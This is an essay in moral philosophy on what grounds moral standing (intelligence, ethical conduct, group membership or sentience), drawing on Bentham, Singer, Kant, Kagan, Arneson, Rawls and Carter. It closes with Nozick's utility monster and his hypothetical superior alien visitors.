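# Whether Intelligence, Ethical Conduct or Group Membership Grounds Moral Standing, and Whether the Inferior Can Harm the Superior

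## What moral standing is and what might ground it

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake. Others then have a reason to treat it decently that does not depend on how the treatment affects anyone else. Someone who slashes a car's tyres wrongs its owner, not the car. If he kicks a dog, many people would think he has wronged the dog itself, whether or not its owner minds.

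Philosophers have long disagreed about which beings have moral standing and what gives it to them. Some ground it in the mind, some in behaviour, and some in membership of a species or other group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* surveys the field and explains that arguments over abortion, the care of severely disabled infants, animal experiments and livestock farming rest partly on the answer. It also describes how often people have denied full standing, or any, to foreigners, women, racial minorities and disabled people.

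Some of those who rank beings as superior and inferior have also held that, in a well-ordered world, the inferior cannot harm the superior. This claim, called the order principle here, implies that the superior need no protection from the inferior. If it is false, the ability of the inferior to harm the superior might itself be a reason to protect everyone equally, as some philosophers have argued.

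### Whether a being counts, how much, and why

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. Most adults are both. A newborn is not an agent, since nobody can sensibly blame it for crying, but nearly everyone thinks that a nurse who neglected it would wrong it.

Moral theories differ on what agents owe a being with standing. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, and that a being has standing if its pleasures and pains count toward that total. Most other theorists hold that agents have reasons to protect a being with standing that don't depend on total welfare and can count against the act that would maximize it. An agent who ignores those reasons acts wrongly and also wrongs that being.

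On either account, the reasons have to be for the being's own sake. Immanuel Kant opposed cruelty to animals on the ground that it might lead people to mistreat one another. His argument gives animals some protection but no moral standing, because the protection is for the sake of people. The reasons also have to bind every agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has one reason not to kill his child because the child is his, and another because of the child's own moral status. An intelligent Martian would lack the first reason but have the second.

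Moral status is how much a being counts, as distinct from whether it counts at all. Many philosophers recognise a highest level, full moral status, which centres on a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. Normally, one may not kill such a being even to save several others. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help it, or to give it a fair share when goods are divided. Lower status could mean weaker reasons of the same kinds, so that killing a dog needs a good justification and killing a fish only a slight one. It could also mean fewer kinds of protection. A chicken, for example, might have a claim against being caused pain but not against being killed painlessly.

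People can easily draw the wrong conclusion about status from what someone ought to do in a particular case. Suppose a rescuer can save either a woman or a rabbit and ought to save the woman. She may have higher status, or the two may have the same status and she may have far more to lose by dying.

People who agree on the other two questions can still disagree about why a being counts. Two people might both hold that a newborn has full status, one because it is human and the other because it will grow up to reason. They will disagree about a human who will never reason, and about a being that reasons but is not human.

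### Mind, conduct, membership and sentience

On the capacity view, standing or status depends on mental capacities such as reason, intelligence or self-awareness. On the conduct view, it depends on how well a being treats others. On the membership view, it depends on belonging to a species or other group.

Any of these grounds can take a strict or a modest form. On a strict capacity view, a being needs reason to have full status, while on a modest one reason is sufficient but other grounds may be too. The grounds can also be combined. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, for instance, grants some status to every being that can feel, but less than full status to many of them.

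The main rival to all three views is that standing depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience is a mental capacity, but it does not require intelligence. The view's best-known statement is a footnote in a 1789 book on law by Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism. The footnote, reprinted in *A Utilitarian View*, asks why the law gave less weight to the interests of animals than to those of humans. Bentham wrote that the law in many places still treated slaves just as English law treated animals. The French, he said, had already seen that black skin was no reason to leave a person at the mercy of a tormentor, and people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs was no better reason. He rejected reason and speech as the dividing line because a grown horse or dog has more of both than a month-old infant. Even if that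 were not so, he thought, reason and speech would be irrelevant, and the question to ask was "Can they suffer?"

Bentham accepted eating meat because he thought that animals do not spend years dreading their deaths and that a slaughterman can kill them more quickly than nature usually does. But he could find no reason to allow people to torment them. His test therefore settles whose pain matters, while whether killing is wrong remains a separate question.

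The philosopher Peter Singer turned Bentham's remark into a general principle, the equal consideration of interests, which holds that similar interests deserve equal weight, no matter who has them. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) argues that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests. A mouse therefore has an interest in not being tormented, while a stone that a schoolboy kicks along the road has no interests, because nothing he does can make it better or worse off.

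Singer bases the principle on his view that human equality is a rule about how to treat people, which no measurement of their abilities could refute. Humans plainly differ in how clever, strong and good they are, so calling them equal cannot mean that they are equal in these respects. He also thinks it is not enough to say that talent cuts across race and sex, because that would answer a racist but not someone who proposed to favour the interests of everyone with an IQ above 100. If the rule does not depend on ability among humans, he sees no ground for limiting it to our species. He condemns doing so as speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species.

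The principle requires equal consideration, which often leads to different treatment. A pig has no use for a vote, so denying it one does not wrong it. But if a burn would cause a pig and a child equal suffering, their suffering counts equally. Singer also allows that the life of a being that is self-aware and plans ahead may be worth more than the life of one that lacks these capacities, so killing can deprive one victim of more than another.

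1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) presents Bentham's challenge as a choice between giving equal consideration to everything that can suffer and naming a difference between all humans and all other animals that justifies hurting only the animals. Defenders of the other views try to name such a difference. Anderson (1993), in *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, argues that sentience is sufficient for standing but not necessary. A tree can be healthy or sick, and Anderson holds that health is as real a good for the tree as for a person.

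### Superior in what respect

Much of the argument about moral standing depends on what "superior" means, and the word has at least four senses. A being may be more intelligent than another, more virtuous (it treats others better), more powerful (it can do more to others than they can do to it), or higher in rank (its place in some order gives it authority or precedence). A being can be superior in one of these respects and inferior in the other three.

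Suppose a brilliant mathematician joins the army as a private, under a less intelligent sergeant. Someone might argue that the private is superior to the sergeant, that inferiors must obey their superiors, and that the sergeant must therefore obey the private. Both premises can be true only if "superior" means more intelligent in the first and higher in rank in the second. If the word has the same meaning in both, one premise is false, because the private does not outrank the sergeant and armies do not require soldiers to obey whoever is more intelligent.

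"Superior" can mean having greater abilities or having authority over others, and confusing the two is easier to notice in a barracks than in discussions of humans and animals. People say that humans are superior to pigs, with language and mathematics in mind, and conclude that humans may use pigs as they like. That conclusion would follow only if humans had some kind of authority over pigs. Singer asks why greater intelligence should entitle humans to exploit other animals if it does not entitle one human to use another. To answer him, someone would have to add the premise that intelligence confers authority over those with less of it, and argue for it.

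Anderson makes the same point while accepting that humans are superior in one sense. He counts members of one species as superior to members of another if more kinds of good are open to them. A tree can flourish, a pig can also enjoy itself, and a person can do both and pursue knowledge. People are therefore superior to prairie dogs in this sense. Anderson denies that this alone permits people to subordinate prairie dogs, because one can accept the ranking and still give similar interests equal weight. In some conflicts the prairie dogs' interests would then prevail.

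### Five beings

The views are hard to tell apart as long as the example is an ordinary decent adult, who can think, behaves tolerably well, belongs to the human species and feels pain. Five other cases separate them:

- an adult of brilliant intellect who is cruel;
- an adult of modest intellect who is kind;
- a newborn child;
- a pig;
- a visitor from another planet, far cleverer than any human, whose conduct and capacity to feel are so far unknown.

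The table uses the most familiar form of the membership view, in which the group is humankind. For the capacity view, it matters whether status rises with every gain in intellect (the graded version) or levels off at a threshold, above which all have equal status.

| | Capacity view | Conduct view | Membership view | Sentience view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant, cruel adult | Full status; above the kind adult if status is graded | Low status, perhaps below an animal's | Full status | Equal consideration |
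| Kind adult of modest intellect | Full status with a threshold; below the cruel adult if status is graded | High status | Full status | Equal consideration |
| Newborn | Less than full status, or none, unless potential counts | Unclear: no conduct to judge | Full status | Equal consideration |
| Pig | Less than full status, or none | Unclear: depends on whether instinct counts as conduct | No status on this ground | Equal consideration |
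| Visitor | Full status; above every human if status is graded | Depends on how it treats others | No status on this ground | Equal consideration if it can feel |

The conduct column is the least settled. In *Moral status, suffering, and compassion*, the philosopher Adam Braus (2025) fills some of its gaps by combining conduct with sentience. He argues that a being's status depends on its capacity to suffer and on how reliably it reduces suffering overall. He ranks a violent psychopath below a guide dog, and he allows status to fall below zero for beings that do enough harm. He judges animals largely by the usual effects of their instincts, so he ranks honeybees above mosquitoes. A newborn has done nothing for anyone, but Braus still ranks it above the animals because parents and others would suffer if people ranked it lower. That is a reason to protect the newborn for the sake of other people,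 like Kant's reason for sparing animals. It is doubtful whether it gives the child standing of its own.

Being human is often proposed as one of several routes to full moral status. On that view, the visitor could still qualify by its intellect despite the blank in the membership column. It would fall outside protection altogether, however wise or gentle it was, only if membership were the sole route.

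Most people's convictions do not match any one column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a commonsense view on which every conscious human, including newborns and people with severe cognitive impairments, has full moral status, and most animals have less. The membership column comes closest to this view, but it is hard to explain why a biological fact such as descent or DNA should matter morally. According to the encyclopedia, none of the leading theories of what grounds moral status has yet fully accounted for the commonsense view, and some philosophers have given it up.

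## Intelligence and other mental capacities as the ground

Most people, if asked why a human counts for more than a rabbit, would probably mention the human mind before human DNA. Humans reason, plan years ahead and understand what is happening to them, while rabbits do little or none of this. Defenders of the capacity view think these differences are what matter morally.

### What a being can lose

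Mental capacities affect what a being can lose. If a woman and a mouse had equally painful toothaches and a dentist could treat only one of them, most people would choose the woman. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees, arguing that a toothache stops people from working, learning and enjoying their friends, while a mouse has no such projects to interrupt.

In *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities defines a creature's capacity for welfare as the range between the best and worst its life can be. How far intelligence widens that range depends on what makes a life go well. If knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, a being that can have them has more to gain and lose than one that cannot. If only pleasure and pain matter, intelligence widens the range only by making experiences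 more pleasant or more painful, and a more intelligent animal does not necessarily feel a burn more intensely.

Singer, who gives equal pains equal weight, could also treat the woman first, because she has more to lose. But even his principle may favour the gifted. Richard Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, points out that if a person's interests are richer than a baboon's, a creative genius's interests may be richer than an average person's. Someone who thought that great intellectual achievements far outweighed all other goods could apply the same rule to everyone's interests and still give most people's very little weight.

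### Kant on rational nature

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, gives reason a much larger role. He writes that beings without reason are things and have value only as means to someone's ends. Rational beings are persons, who exist as ends in themselves, and nobody may use them merely as means. Someone who makes a promise he intends to break uses another person this way, because the victim could not agree to the plan.

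Kant's argument starts from the claim that each rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being does so on the same rational ground, so the claim that anyone makes for himself holds equally for all the others. At this point in the book, Kant offers the step about other rational beings only as a postulate and leaves its defence for the last section.

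McManus, in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, quotes Kant's contrast between price and dignity. Things that meet people's needs have a market price, and things that suit their taste have a "fancy price". Something of equal value can replace anything that has a price. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity, so no amount of useful goods could make up for sacrificing a person.

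This dignity does not depend on cleverness, so a scholar and a labourer who can both tell right from wrong, and act on it, have the same dignity. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics* quotes Kant telling his students in 1784 that rational beings are ends in themselves because they have freedom, and that reason is merely a means. In a passage that Arneson reproduces, Kant admits that he used to despise ignorant people and believe that knowledge alone gave humanity its honour, until reading Rousseau changed his mind.

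Kant's theory is therefore a capacity view that gives most adults equal standing, whatever their IQ. It includes rational beings of any species, but it classes pigs and, on the face of it, newborns as things.

### Kagan's hierarchy

Few people today would call a pig a thing, and one way to avoid doing so is to hold that moral status comes in degrees. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan defends this view in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) and summarises his argument in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He argues that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees and that, unless something special prevents it, a being with more of them should count for more. He concludes that people have higher status than animals, and that some animals have higher status than others.

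Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, explains that Kagan considers either sentience or agency enough for moral standing. Agency here means having preferences, however simple, about how one's life goes, so a being that wanted things but felt nothing would still count. For Kagan, how much a being counts depends on how developed its psychological capacities are.

Status works as a weight on a being's interests. The weighted value of a harm or benefit is its size multiplied by the status of the being that receives it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a status of 1, a rabbit has a status of 0.1, and a bad toothache causes 10 units of harm.

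| | Person's harm, weighted | Rabbit's harm, weighted | With equal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the same toothache | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 10 against 10 |
| The person also loses work worth 5 units | 15 × 1 = 15 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 15 against 10 |
| The rabbit's pain is twelve times as bad | 10 × 1 = 10 | 120 × 0.1 = 12 | 10 against 120 |

Singer rejects the claim in the top row, that the person comes first even when both have the same amount at stake. In the middle row, he would help the person too, but only because she has more at stake. The bottom row shows that a being with a low weight still counts. At these weights, eleven rabbits with toothaches would also outweigh one person with a toothache.

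A theorist who believes in rights can use status differently. Lloyd describes a rule that forbids causing pain unless it produces some multiple of that amount in pleasure. The multiple rises with the victim's status. If it were, to invent numbers again, 1,000 for a person and 100 for a rabbit, causing 10 units of pain to a person would have to produce 10,000 units of pleasure, and causing the same pain to a rabbit would have to produce 1,000. Many people seem to think this way. They would forbid a surgeon to kill one healthy human for organs that would save five others, but would let a vet do the same with rabbits. Kagan also adjusts the right of self-defence for status.

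Kagan supports his ranking with the toothache case, in which he thinks it more important to relieve the human. As Lloyd's explanation shows, however, the case doesn't settle whether the human's pain matters more because of status or because the human has more at stake. Lloyd proposes a cleaner test, in which a person and a dog each stub a toe while walking along doing nothing in particular. The pains are equal and brief, come without warning and leave no memory. Lloyd sees no reason to think that the person's pain matters more. He concedes that a defender of hierarchy could reply that status affects only harms above a certain severity, but this reply gives up the simple rule of multiplying every harm by the status of the one who suffers it.

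Ouyang considers another of Kagan's arguments stronger. Many people believe that justice requires reducing inequalities in welfare or giving priority to the worst off. Most animals seem to be much worse off than most people. If animals had the same status as people, justice would require people to spend most of their resources on animals. Kagan finds that absurd and concludes that animals must have lower status.

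Ouyang doubts that anyone should trust this reaction. A Chinese emperor would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to his subjects, and he would have been wrong. People are far more powerful than animals, which cannot protest or revolt, so human intuitions about what animals may claim have been corrected even less than the emperor's. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?*, deny that equal status would demand so much. As Ouyang describes their argument, animals may be better off than Kagan supposes, and people often have no effective way to help them. Ouyang's own point weakens Kagan's evidence, but he acknowledges that it does not show that animals have equal status.

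Kagan calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions", and he does not offer his ranking as a defence of current farming or animal experiments. Even if an animal's pain counted for only a tenth as much as the same pain in a person, the pain of ten animals would count for as much as that of one person, and farms hold billions of animals.

### Newton's talent and other people's rights

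If status rises with mental capacity, more intelligent people should have higher status than less intelligent people. Some of the best-known writing against slavery attacks this kind of argument. In 1808 the French bishop Henri Grégoire sent a book about the literary achievements of Black writers to Thomas Jefferson, who had publicly doubted whether Black people were as intelligent as white people. Jefferson replied in February 1809 that he would be glad to see his doubts refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He gave the example of Isaac Newton, whose superior mind did not make him lord of other people's persons or property.

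Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people during his life, and later in 1809, in a letter to Joel Barlow, he mocked Grégoire's evidence and belittled the Black almanac-maker Benjamin Banneker. But his principle that rights do not depend on talent would stand even if his doubts about Black people's abilities were correct. Someone who bases equal rights on equal talent must first show that talents are equal, which Jefferson's principle makes unnecessary.

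In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, a fragment that editors tentatively date to 1854, Lincoln argues that if A can prove he may enslave B, B can use the same proof to justify enslaving A. If A appeals to his lighter skin, he must be the slave of anyone lighter than himself. If he appeals to his intellect, he must be slave to the first man he meets "with an intellect superior to" his own. The same problem arises if he appeals to self-interest, since B may also have an interest in owning A.

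Lincoln's argument is a test of consistency. It would not persuade a slaveholder who was willing to be enslaved by someone more intelligent, but presumably few were. It also works against justifying slavery by any other quality that comes in degrees, because almost everyone has less of that quality than somebody else.

Both men were attacking the idea that greater intelligence entitles one person to rule or own another. Kagan's hierarchy includes no such entitlement. He could agree that Newton had no right to rule or own anyone and still hold that Newton's pain counted for slightly more than his cook's. His view still faces what he calls the problem of normal variation. Ordinary adults differ in memory, reasoning and self-control, so on his two premises they should differ in status.

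Kagan's quick answer is that the differences between ordinary adults are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so people may ignore them in practice. But a tiny difference can still break a tie. Suppose the cleverer of two patients has a status of 1.01 and the other has 0.99 (invented figures). If they are in equal pain and the hospital has one dose of painkiller, the cleverer patient should always get it, unless there is some reason to ignore the difference. Ouyang notes that Kagan expects most people to reject any difference in status between ordinary adults, however small. Kagan therefore offers a more elaborate answer, which depends on a threshold.

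### Humans with no more capacity than some animals

Another objection is that, whichever mental capacity is said to give humans higher status than animals, some humans have no more of it than some animals do. Bentham made this point about infants, and it also holds for some adults with profound cognitive disabilities. If that capacity determined status, these humans would have no higher status than those animals. Philosophers call this the argument from species overlap, or from marginal cases.

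Singer uses the argument to raise the moral standing of the animals, but someone else could use it to lower that of the humans, since it does not establish which belief to give up. Most people would like to do neither. Anyone who wants to keep all humans above all animals has to distinguish them by something other than present capacity. One common candidate is membership of the human species.

Kagan prefers to widen the list of capacities that count. A sentient baby cannot yet read novels, but Kagan thinks its potential to do so raises its status. He thinks a man left cognitively impaired by a car accident ten years ago also has a higher status because he could have been an ordinary adult today. Kagan calls the fact that a being could have been a person "modal personhood". It comes in degrees, depending on how different the world would have to have been. Lloyd points out that his dog Fido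 might also have been a person if scientists had invented a gene therapy that gave dogs advanced minds, but that world is so remote from ours that the possibility raises Fido's status very little.

People born with a disabling genetic condition are a harder case. They could have been persons only if they could have had different genes. On one view of identity, a child with different genes would have been a different child, so someone with such a condition could never have been a person. Kagan rejects that view of identity but, as Lloyd notes, does not explain why.

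Lloyd thinks every theory of this kind faces a dilemma. If status depends on actual capacities, some disabled humans will have much lower status than other people, which he finds unacceptable. If it depends on something less direct, such as what a being might have been, it is hard to see why that property should matter so much. Everyday comparisons support him. A medical student may not yet prescribe drugs, however likely she is to qualify, and a man who nearly inherited a fortune is no richer for it. His bad luck seems to be a reason for sympathy or extra help, but it is not obvious how such luck could also raise someone's status.

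Even after the adjustment, Kagan still believes that humans with the most severe impairments count for less than other people. He keeps this view because the alternatives seem worse to him. Many people will find it unacceptable because, as Lloyd says, they think it is just as wrong to kill a severely impaired human for his organs as to kill anyone else.

### Comparing minds across species

The overlap argument assumes that people can compare human and animal minds. One might deny this, since nobody knows quite what intelligence test would be fair to both a child and a horse. Arneson replies that denying it does not help anyone who wants to rank humans higher. If human and animal abilities cannot be compared, human abilities are only different, not superior, and cannot justify a superior status. If rough comparisons are good enough to place humans above dogs, they also show that some dogs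 are above some humans.

Rough comparisons may not be precise enough for Kagan's purposes. Rethink Priorities lists about a dozen traits that might affect capacity for welfare or status, including self-awareness, long-term planning, communication, creativity, sociability and the intensity of feelings. One animal may do better than another on some of these and worse on others. For example, a solitary animal might solve hard puzzles, while a sociable one solves only easy puzzles but recognises hundreds of companions. Whether the first has the more developed mind depends on how much weight each trait gets, and no experiment could settle those weights. Arneson similarly finds it hard to say whether a child's interest in jigsaw puzzles is more complex than a dog's interest in smells.

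Kagan offers an illustrative sorting of animals but admits that he knows too little about their abilities to defend it. He puts squid in the top group with great apes, dolphins and whales. Dogs, pigs and parrots come next, then rabbits, cows and squirrels, then fish, reptiles and most birds, with insects and spiders last. A single category for fish may be too coarse. Rethink Priorities warns that fish and insects are enormously varied groups, and that people often treat all members of each as having the same status.

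Moral status could depend on mental capacity even if mental capacity is hard to measure. But doubts about measurement make the graded view risky to apply. Kagan says that most people underestimate the minds of animals, and anyone who ranks other beings has an interest in choosing tests that favour their own kind.

### A line above which everyone is equal

A threshold is meant to keep humans above animals without ranking humans against one another. The American political philosopher John Rawls proposed the best-known version in section 77 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that moral personality entitles a being to equal justice. Moral personality consists of the capacity for a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life) and the capacity for a sense of justice.

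People have these capacities to different degrees, so Rawls relied on what he called a range property. He illustrated it with a circle, in which some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. Likewise, everyone with at least the minimum capacity for moral personality is equally within the range, and being within it confers equal rights.

Arneson thinks Rawls has picked out roughly the right capacities but has not explained why only being above or below the line should matter. Suppose someone ranked living things by height, held that taller is better, and gave first-class moral status to everyone over six feet. If height determined status, someone seven feet tall should have more status than someone an inch over the line. Extra height cannot matter a great deal up to six feet and not at all after that unless something explains the change.

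Part of his complaint is that any exact position for the line looks arbitrary. Replacing the line with a band partly answers this. Beings below the band are not persons, beings above it are, and those within it have an uncertain status. The band can be wide enough that the difference between its two edges is plainly important.

A thick line doesn't address the differences above it, however. On a scale of rational capacity with invented scores, a being just below the band might score 40, a person just above it 60, and a saint with a brilliant moral mind 100. The 20-point difference between the first two separates a person from something less than a person, yet the 40-point difference between the ordinary person and the saint is supposed to have no effect on status. Arneson imagines someone who claims that the larger difference matters just as much as the smaller one, and asks, "What mistake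 does this claim embody?"

Drawing a line for personhood at some level of mental capacity also has a strange effect, because having less ability strengthens a being's claim to help until it falls below the line, where it loses most of that claim. Many people believe, as Arneson does, that a just society does more for those with fewer natural advantages. If a holiday in Bermuda would do equal good to a woman with a lifelong mental illness and to someone already well off, he would give it to the woman. But if mental capacity also determines who is a person, someone with still less of it falls below the line and has a much weaker claim than she does.

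McMahan tried to avoid this by measuring misfortune against a being's own native potential. A rhinoceros that cannot enjoy opera is not unfortunate, because it never could have enjoyed opera. If a brain injury left the philosopher Bertrand Russell with very limited mental powers, he would be more unfortunate than someone born with the same limits. Arneson responds with an example of three people. The first is poor and has little intelligence or charm. The second is poor but clever and charming. The third is rich and was extraordinarily gifted until an accident reduced her talents to ordinary ones, though her prospects are still as good as the second person's. She has fallen furthest below her potential, so on McMahan's account society should tax the other two to compensate her. Arneson calls this result crazy, or at least highly counterintuitive.

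### Capacities that do not come in degrees

If the relevant capacity were one that a being either had or lacked, there would be no differences above the threshold to explain away. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons are beings with second-order volitions, meaning that they want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. A smoker has a second-order volition if he wants to act on his desire to quit rather than on his craving.

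Arneson objects that a being could have a second-order volition without much of a mind. He imagines a kind of deer that, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion at its ordinary desire to graze and wants that desire to stop. The deer doesn't reflect before or after having this feeling. Nobody would think the feeling made these deer persons while otherwise identical deer were mere animals. He also imagines thoughtful creatures on another planet whose desires always agree with their judgement, so they never need to form desires about their desires. They would lack second-order volitions but still seem to be persons.

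Kant's capacity to set oneself an end looks more important. One might hold that someone who can set only simple ends has this capacity as fully as anyone else. But Arneson describes a being with so little brain power that it sets itself an end only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time the end is lunch. If the bare capacity were enough, this being would be a person. He thinks people actually respect the ability to choose sensible ends at a reasonable pace after weighing complicated considerations, and this ability comes in degrees.

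A Kantian may instead ground moral standing in the will to do what one believes is right, which a person of modest intellect can have as firmly as a professor. Arneson doubts that such a will is always valuable. If someone's moral judgement were always wrong, it would be better for everyone if he were too weak to act on it. People also differ in how well they resist temptation, and even in how hard they can try, partly because of their genes and upbringing. Adding capacities such as sympathy, friendliness and love does not help, because a person may fall as far short of Mother Teresa in warmth as of Einstein in intellect.

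### Carter and opacity respect

The political philosopher Ian Carter accepts that differences in capacity above the line are real, but holds that people have a moral reason not to take them into account. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that respecting persons means attending to their outward features as agents without looking inside to assess how capable they are. He describes this as treating people as "opaque" and calls it opacity respect.

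For example, a clerk at a polling station checks that a voter is on the register but does not ask how well he understands the budget. He could reasonably feel insulted if she did. She need not believe that all voters understand it equally well, but her job is to treat each of them as a competent adult without inquiring further.

Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, applies this to range properties. We can have good reasons to consider only whether someone is within the range without denying that people within it differ. He also holds that societies construct a person's moral or political status, and that they ought to base it on being within the range, not directly on the varying capacities underneath. This provides a direct reply to Arneson. Differences below the range matter because they determine whether there is an agent to respect, but once there is one, grading that agent's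 capacities is itself a failure of respect.

Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, considers the objection that his theory would forbid ordinary judgements, such as those teachers make when marking essays or employers make when interviewing applicants. One reply is that only the state must treat people as opaque. Another is that individuals must treat one another as opaque in their basic capacities as agents, while the state must also do so for some less basic capacities. On the second reply, a teacher may judge an essay but may not treat its writer as less of a person because it is bad.

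Carter's reply works only if respect requires people not to examine one another's capacities, and Arneson could ask why it should. If the answer is that everyone above the line deserves equal respect, Carter has assumed the equality he set out to explain. If the answer is that an agent has a claim not to have others inspect and rank her, the reply depends less on that assumption, but one could still ask why a more capable agent's claim isn't stronger. Somebody also has to examine the capacities of people near the line to find out which side they are on. And since opacity respect is a way of treating agents, it does not protect a newborn or a pig.

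### A few broad levels

Kagan explains equality among adults by the limitations of the people who have to apply moral rules. He argues that because people make mistakes with rules that are too complicated, a sound moral theory should choose its rules with people's actual knowledge and motivation in mind, an approach he calls practical realism. If morality had hundreds of levels of status, people would constantly put beings on the wrong one. He conjectures that there are about half a dozen levels at most, with one for persons and the rest for animals. Status therefore stays the same over a wide range of capacity and then jumps at the next level. Since there are so few levels, all ordinary adults almost certainly fall on the same one.

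Under such rules, people would normally assign status by species, because nobody can test each animal's mind before dealing with it, but they would make exceptions in clear cases. If a golden retriever took a miraculous vitamin and began to write poetry and discuss its summer plans, it should have the status of a person. Humans with severe impairments might have a lower status than other humans. But Kagan thinks people might never bring themselves to follow a rule that lowered the status of impaired humans, or might be unable to apply it accurately, and that in either case the best rules might give all but the most severely impaired the same status as everyone else.

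This answers Arneson without claiming that minds just above a line are special. It leaves out finer distinctions among adults because people would get them wrong. Kagan concedes that the same reasoning could in principle leave only one level for all animals and people, but he thinks this would underrate people's ability to tell a person from a fish.

Ouyang objects that the number of levels would then depend on who is judging. He imagines an alien who can keep track of more than 100,000 levels and sees that Peter has slightly greater capacities than Luka. The alien gives Peter a status of 1.1 and Luka a status of 1, whereas humans give both a status of 1. A doctor can save only one of them, and Luka's remaining life is slightly more valuable, at 1.05 units against Peter's 1. Weighted by status on the human system, Luka's life counts for 1.05 and Peter's for 1, so the doctor should save Luka.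 On the alien's system, Peter's counts for 1.1 and Luka's for 1.05, so the doctor should save Peter. If each system is true for those who use it, both answers are correct, which Ouyang finds implausible.

One could reply that different communities may need different rules, but that is easier to accept about which side of the road to drive on than about whether Peter counts for more than Luka. Ouyang adds that the problem would return without any aliens if people learned to measure one another's minds more accurately, because adults would then no longer count as equals.

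Arneson considers a similar approach, which treats equality as a useful working rule because people are bad at judging one another's rational powers and are swayed by prejudice. He thinks it worth exploring but doubts that it captures what most people believe. He takes it as undisputed that many people are cleverer than he is, yet he still expects his right to live as he chooses to count for as much as theirs. The law also protects people with severe dementia equally, although nobody much doubts that their mental powers have declined.

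### What the status protects

Arneson ends his search disappointed. He counts it in favour of utilitarianism that it compares interests rather than persons, and so does not need to show that persons are equal. Galeotti (2018) describes how the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni instead starts by provisionally assuming moral equality, then looks at ways people violate it and asks what makes those violations wrong. This approach does not require first finding a property that all humans share to the same degree.

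Perhaps the most promising answer to Arneson depends on what a particular kind of status protects. In many countries, an adult who understands a proposed operation well enough may refuse it, and a professor of medicine has no stronger right to refuse than her gardener does. The right protects a patient's control over his own body. Differences in understanding matter below a certain level because a patient needs that much understanding to exercise this control. The professor and the gardener are both above that level, and a surgeon who operated on either of them without consent would take the control away completely. The professor might have made better use of it, and so might lose more, but that would not give her a stronger right to it.

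This reasoning suits rights to run one's own life, which only a being with some power of choice can use. It does not extend to pain, because a being needs no understanding to be hurt by a burn. The threshold explains why the professor and the gardener have the same right to refuse surgery, but it gives no reason to discount the suffering of a newborn or a pig.

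## Whether more capable beings would outrank humans

Defenders of the capacity view have mostly used it to explain why humans count for more than other animals, but the view does not guarantee that humans will always rank highest. If a person has higher status than a mouse because of a more developed mind, a being whose mind surpassed a person's by as much should have higher status than a person, unless status stops rising at some level. Nobody has met such a being, but philosophers have imagined visitors from other planets, people with greatly enhanced minds, and artificial minds.

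### Nozick's monster and his visitors

The best-known imaginary case comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described a utility monster, a being that gains far more happiness from others' sacrifices than they lose by making them. Suppose, for example, that a loaf of bread would give a hungry person 10 units of happiness and the monster 1,000. A utilitarian with one loaf should give it to the monster. If the monster's appetite never weakens, the next loaf should go to it too, and so on until everyone else has starved. Utilitarianism also implies that people should let the monster eat them if it would enjoy that enough. Nozick found this unacceptable and counted it against utilitarianism.

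A utility monster can take priority over humans without having a higher moral status. A unit of its happiness counts exactly as much as a unit of anyone else's, and it comes first only because it has more at stake. Singer's equal consideration of interests therefore offers humans little protection against a being with a vastly greater capacity for welfare.

Derek Parfit replied, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly. For the world's happiness to be greatest when one being has everything, that being's life would have to be better than billions of human lives combined. People who try to picture the monster probably imagine something more like a glutton. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Richard Chappell argues that this failure of imagination may be enough to explain why people recoil from the case, even if utilitarianism is true. He then changes the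 case so that other people's sacrifices would relieve the monster's terrible suffering, and helping it seems less absurd. But relieving agony usually seems more urgent than adding pleasure to a life that is already good, so Nozick's original monster may still be a problem for utilitarianism.

Nozick himself believed in side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would result. He considered a mixed position, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which people may use an animal whenever the total benefit exceeds the harm, but may not use a person this way. He then asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to humans as humans think they stand to animals, and whether those beings could use humans on the same terms. He described a scale with three statuses:

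- Nobody may sacrifice a being with the first status for the sake of any other.
- Others may sacrifice a being with the second status, but only for the sake of beings higher on the scale.
- Others may sacrifice a being with the third status for the sake of beings at its own level or above.

Most people would give humans the first status and animals the third. Nozick suggested that humans might have the second. Human experience can't settle which is right, because the first and second statuses protect humans equally until they meet a being higher on the scale. The common conviction that nobody may sacrifice one human for others is consistent with both views.

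Nozick also imagined visitors who pass in childhood through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in humans, and then go through fourteen more. They cannot explain the later stages to humans, but they report that they now see it is permissible to sacrifice humans to preserve their own higher capacities. He pointed out that a later stage may be worse, as senility is. Still, he thought that people who admit they could be wrong can't easily ignore what such beings believe.

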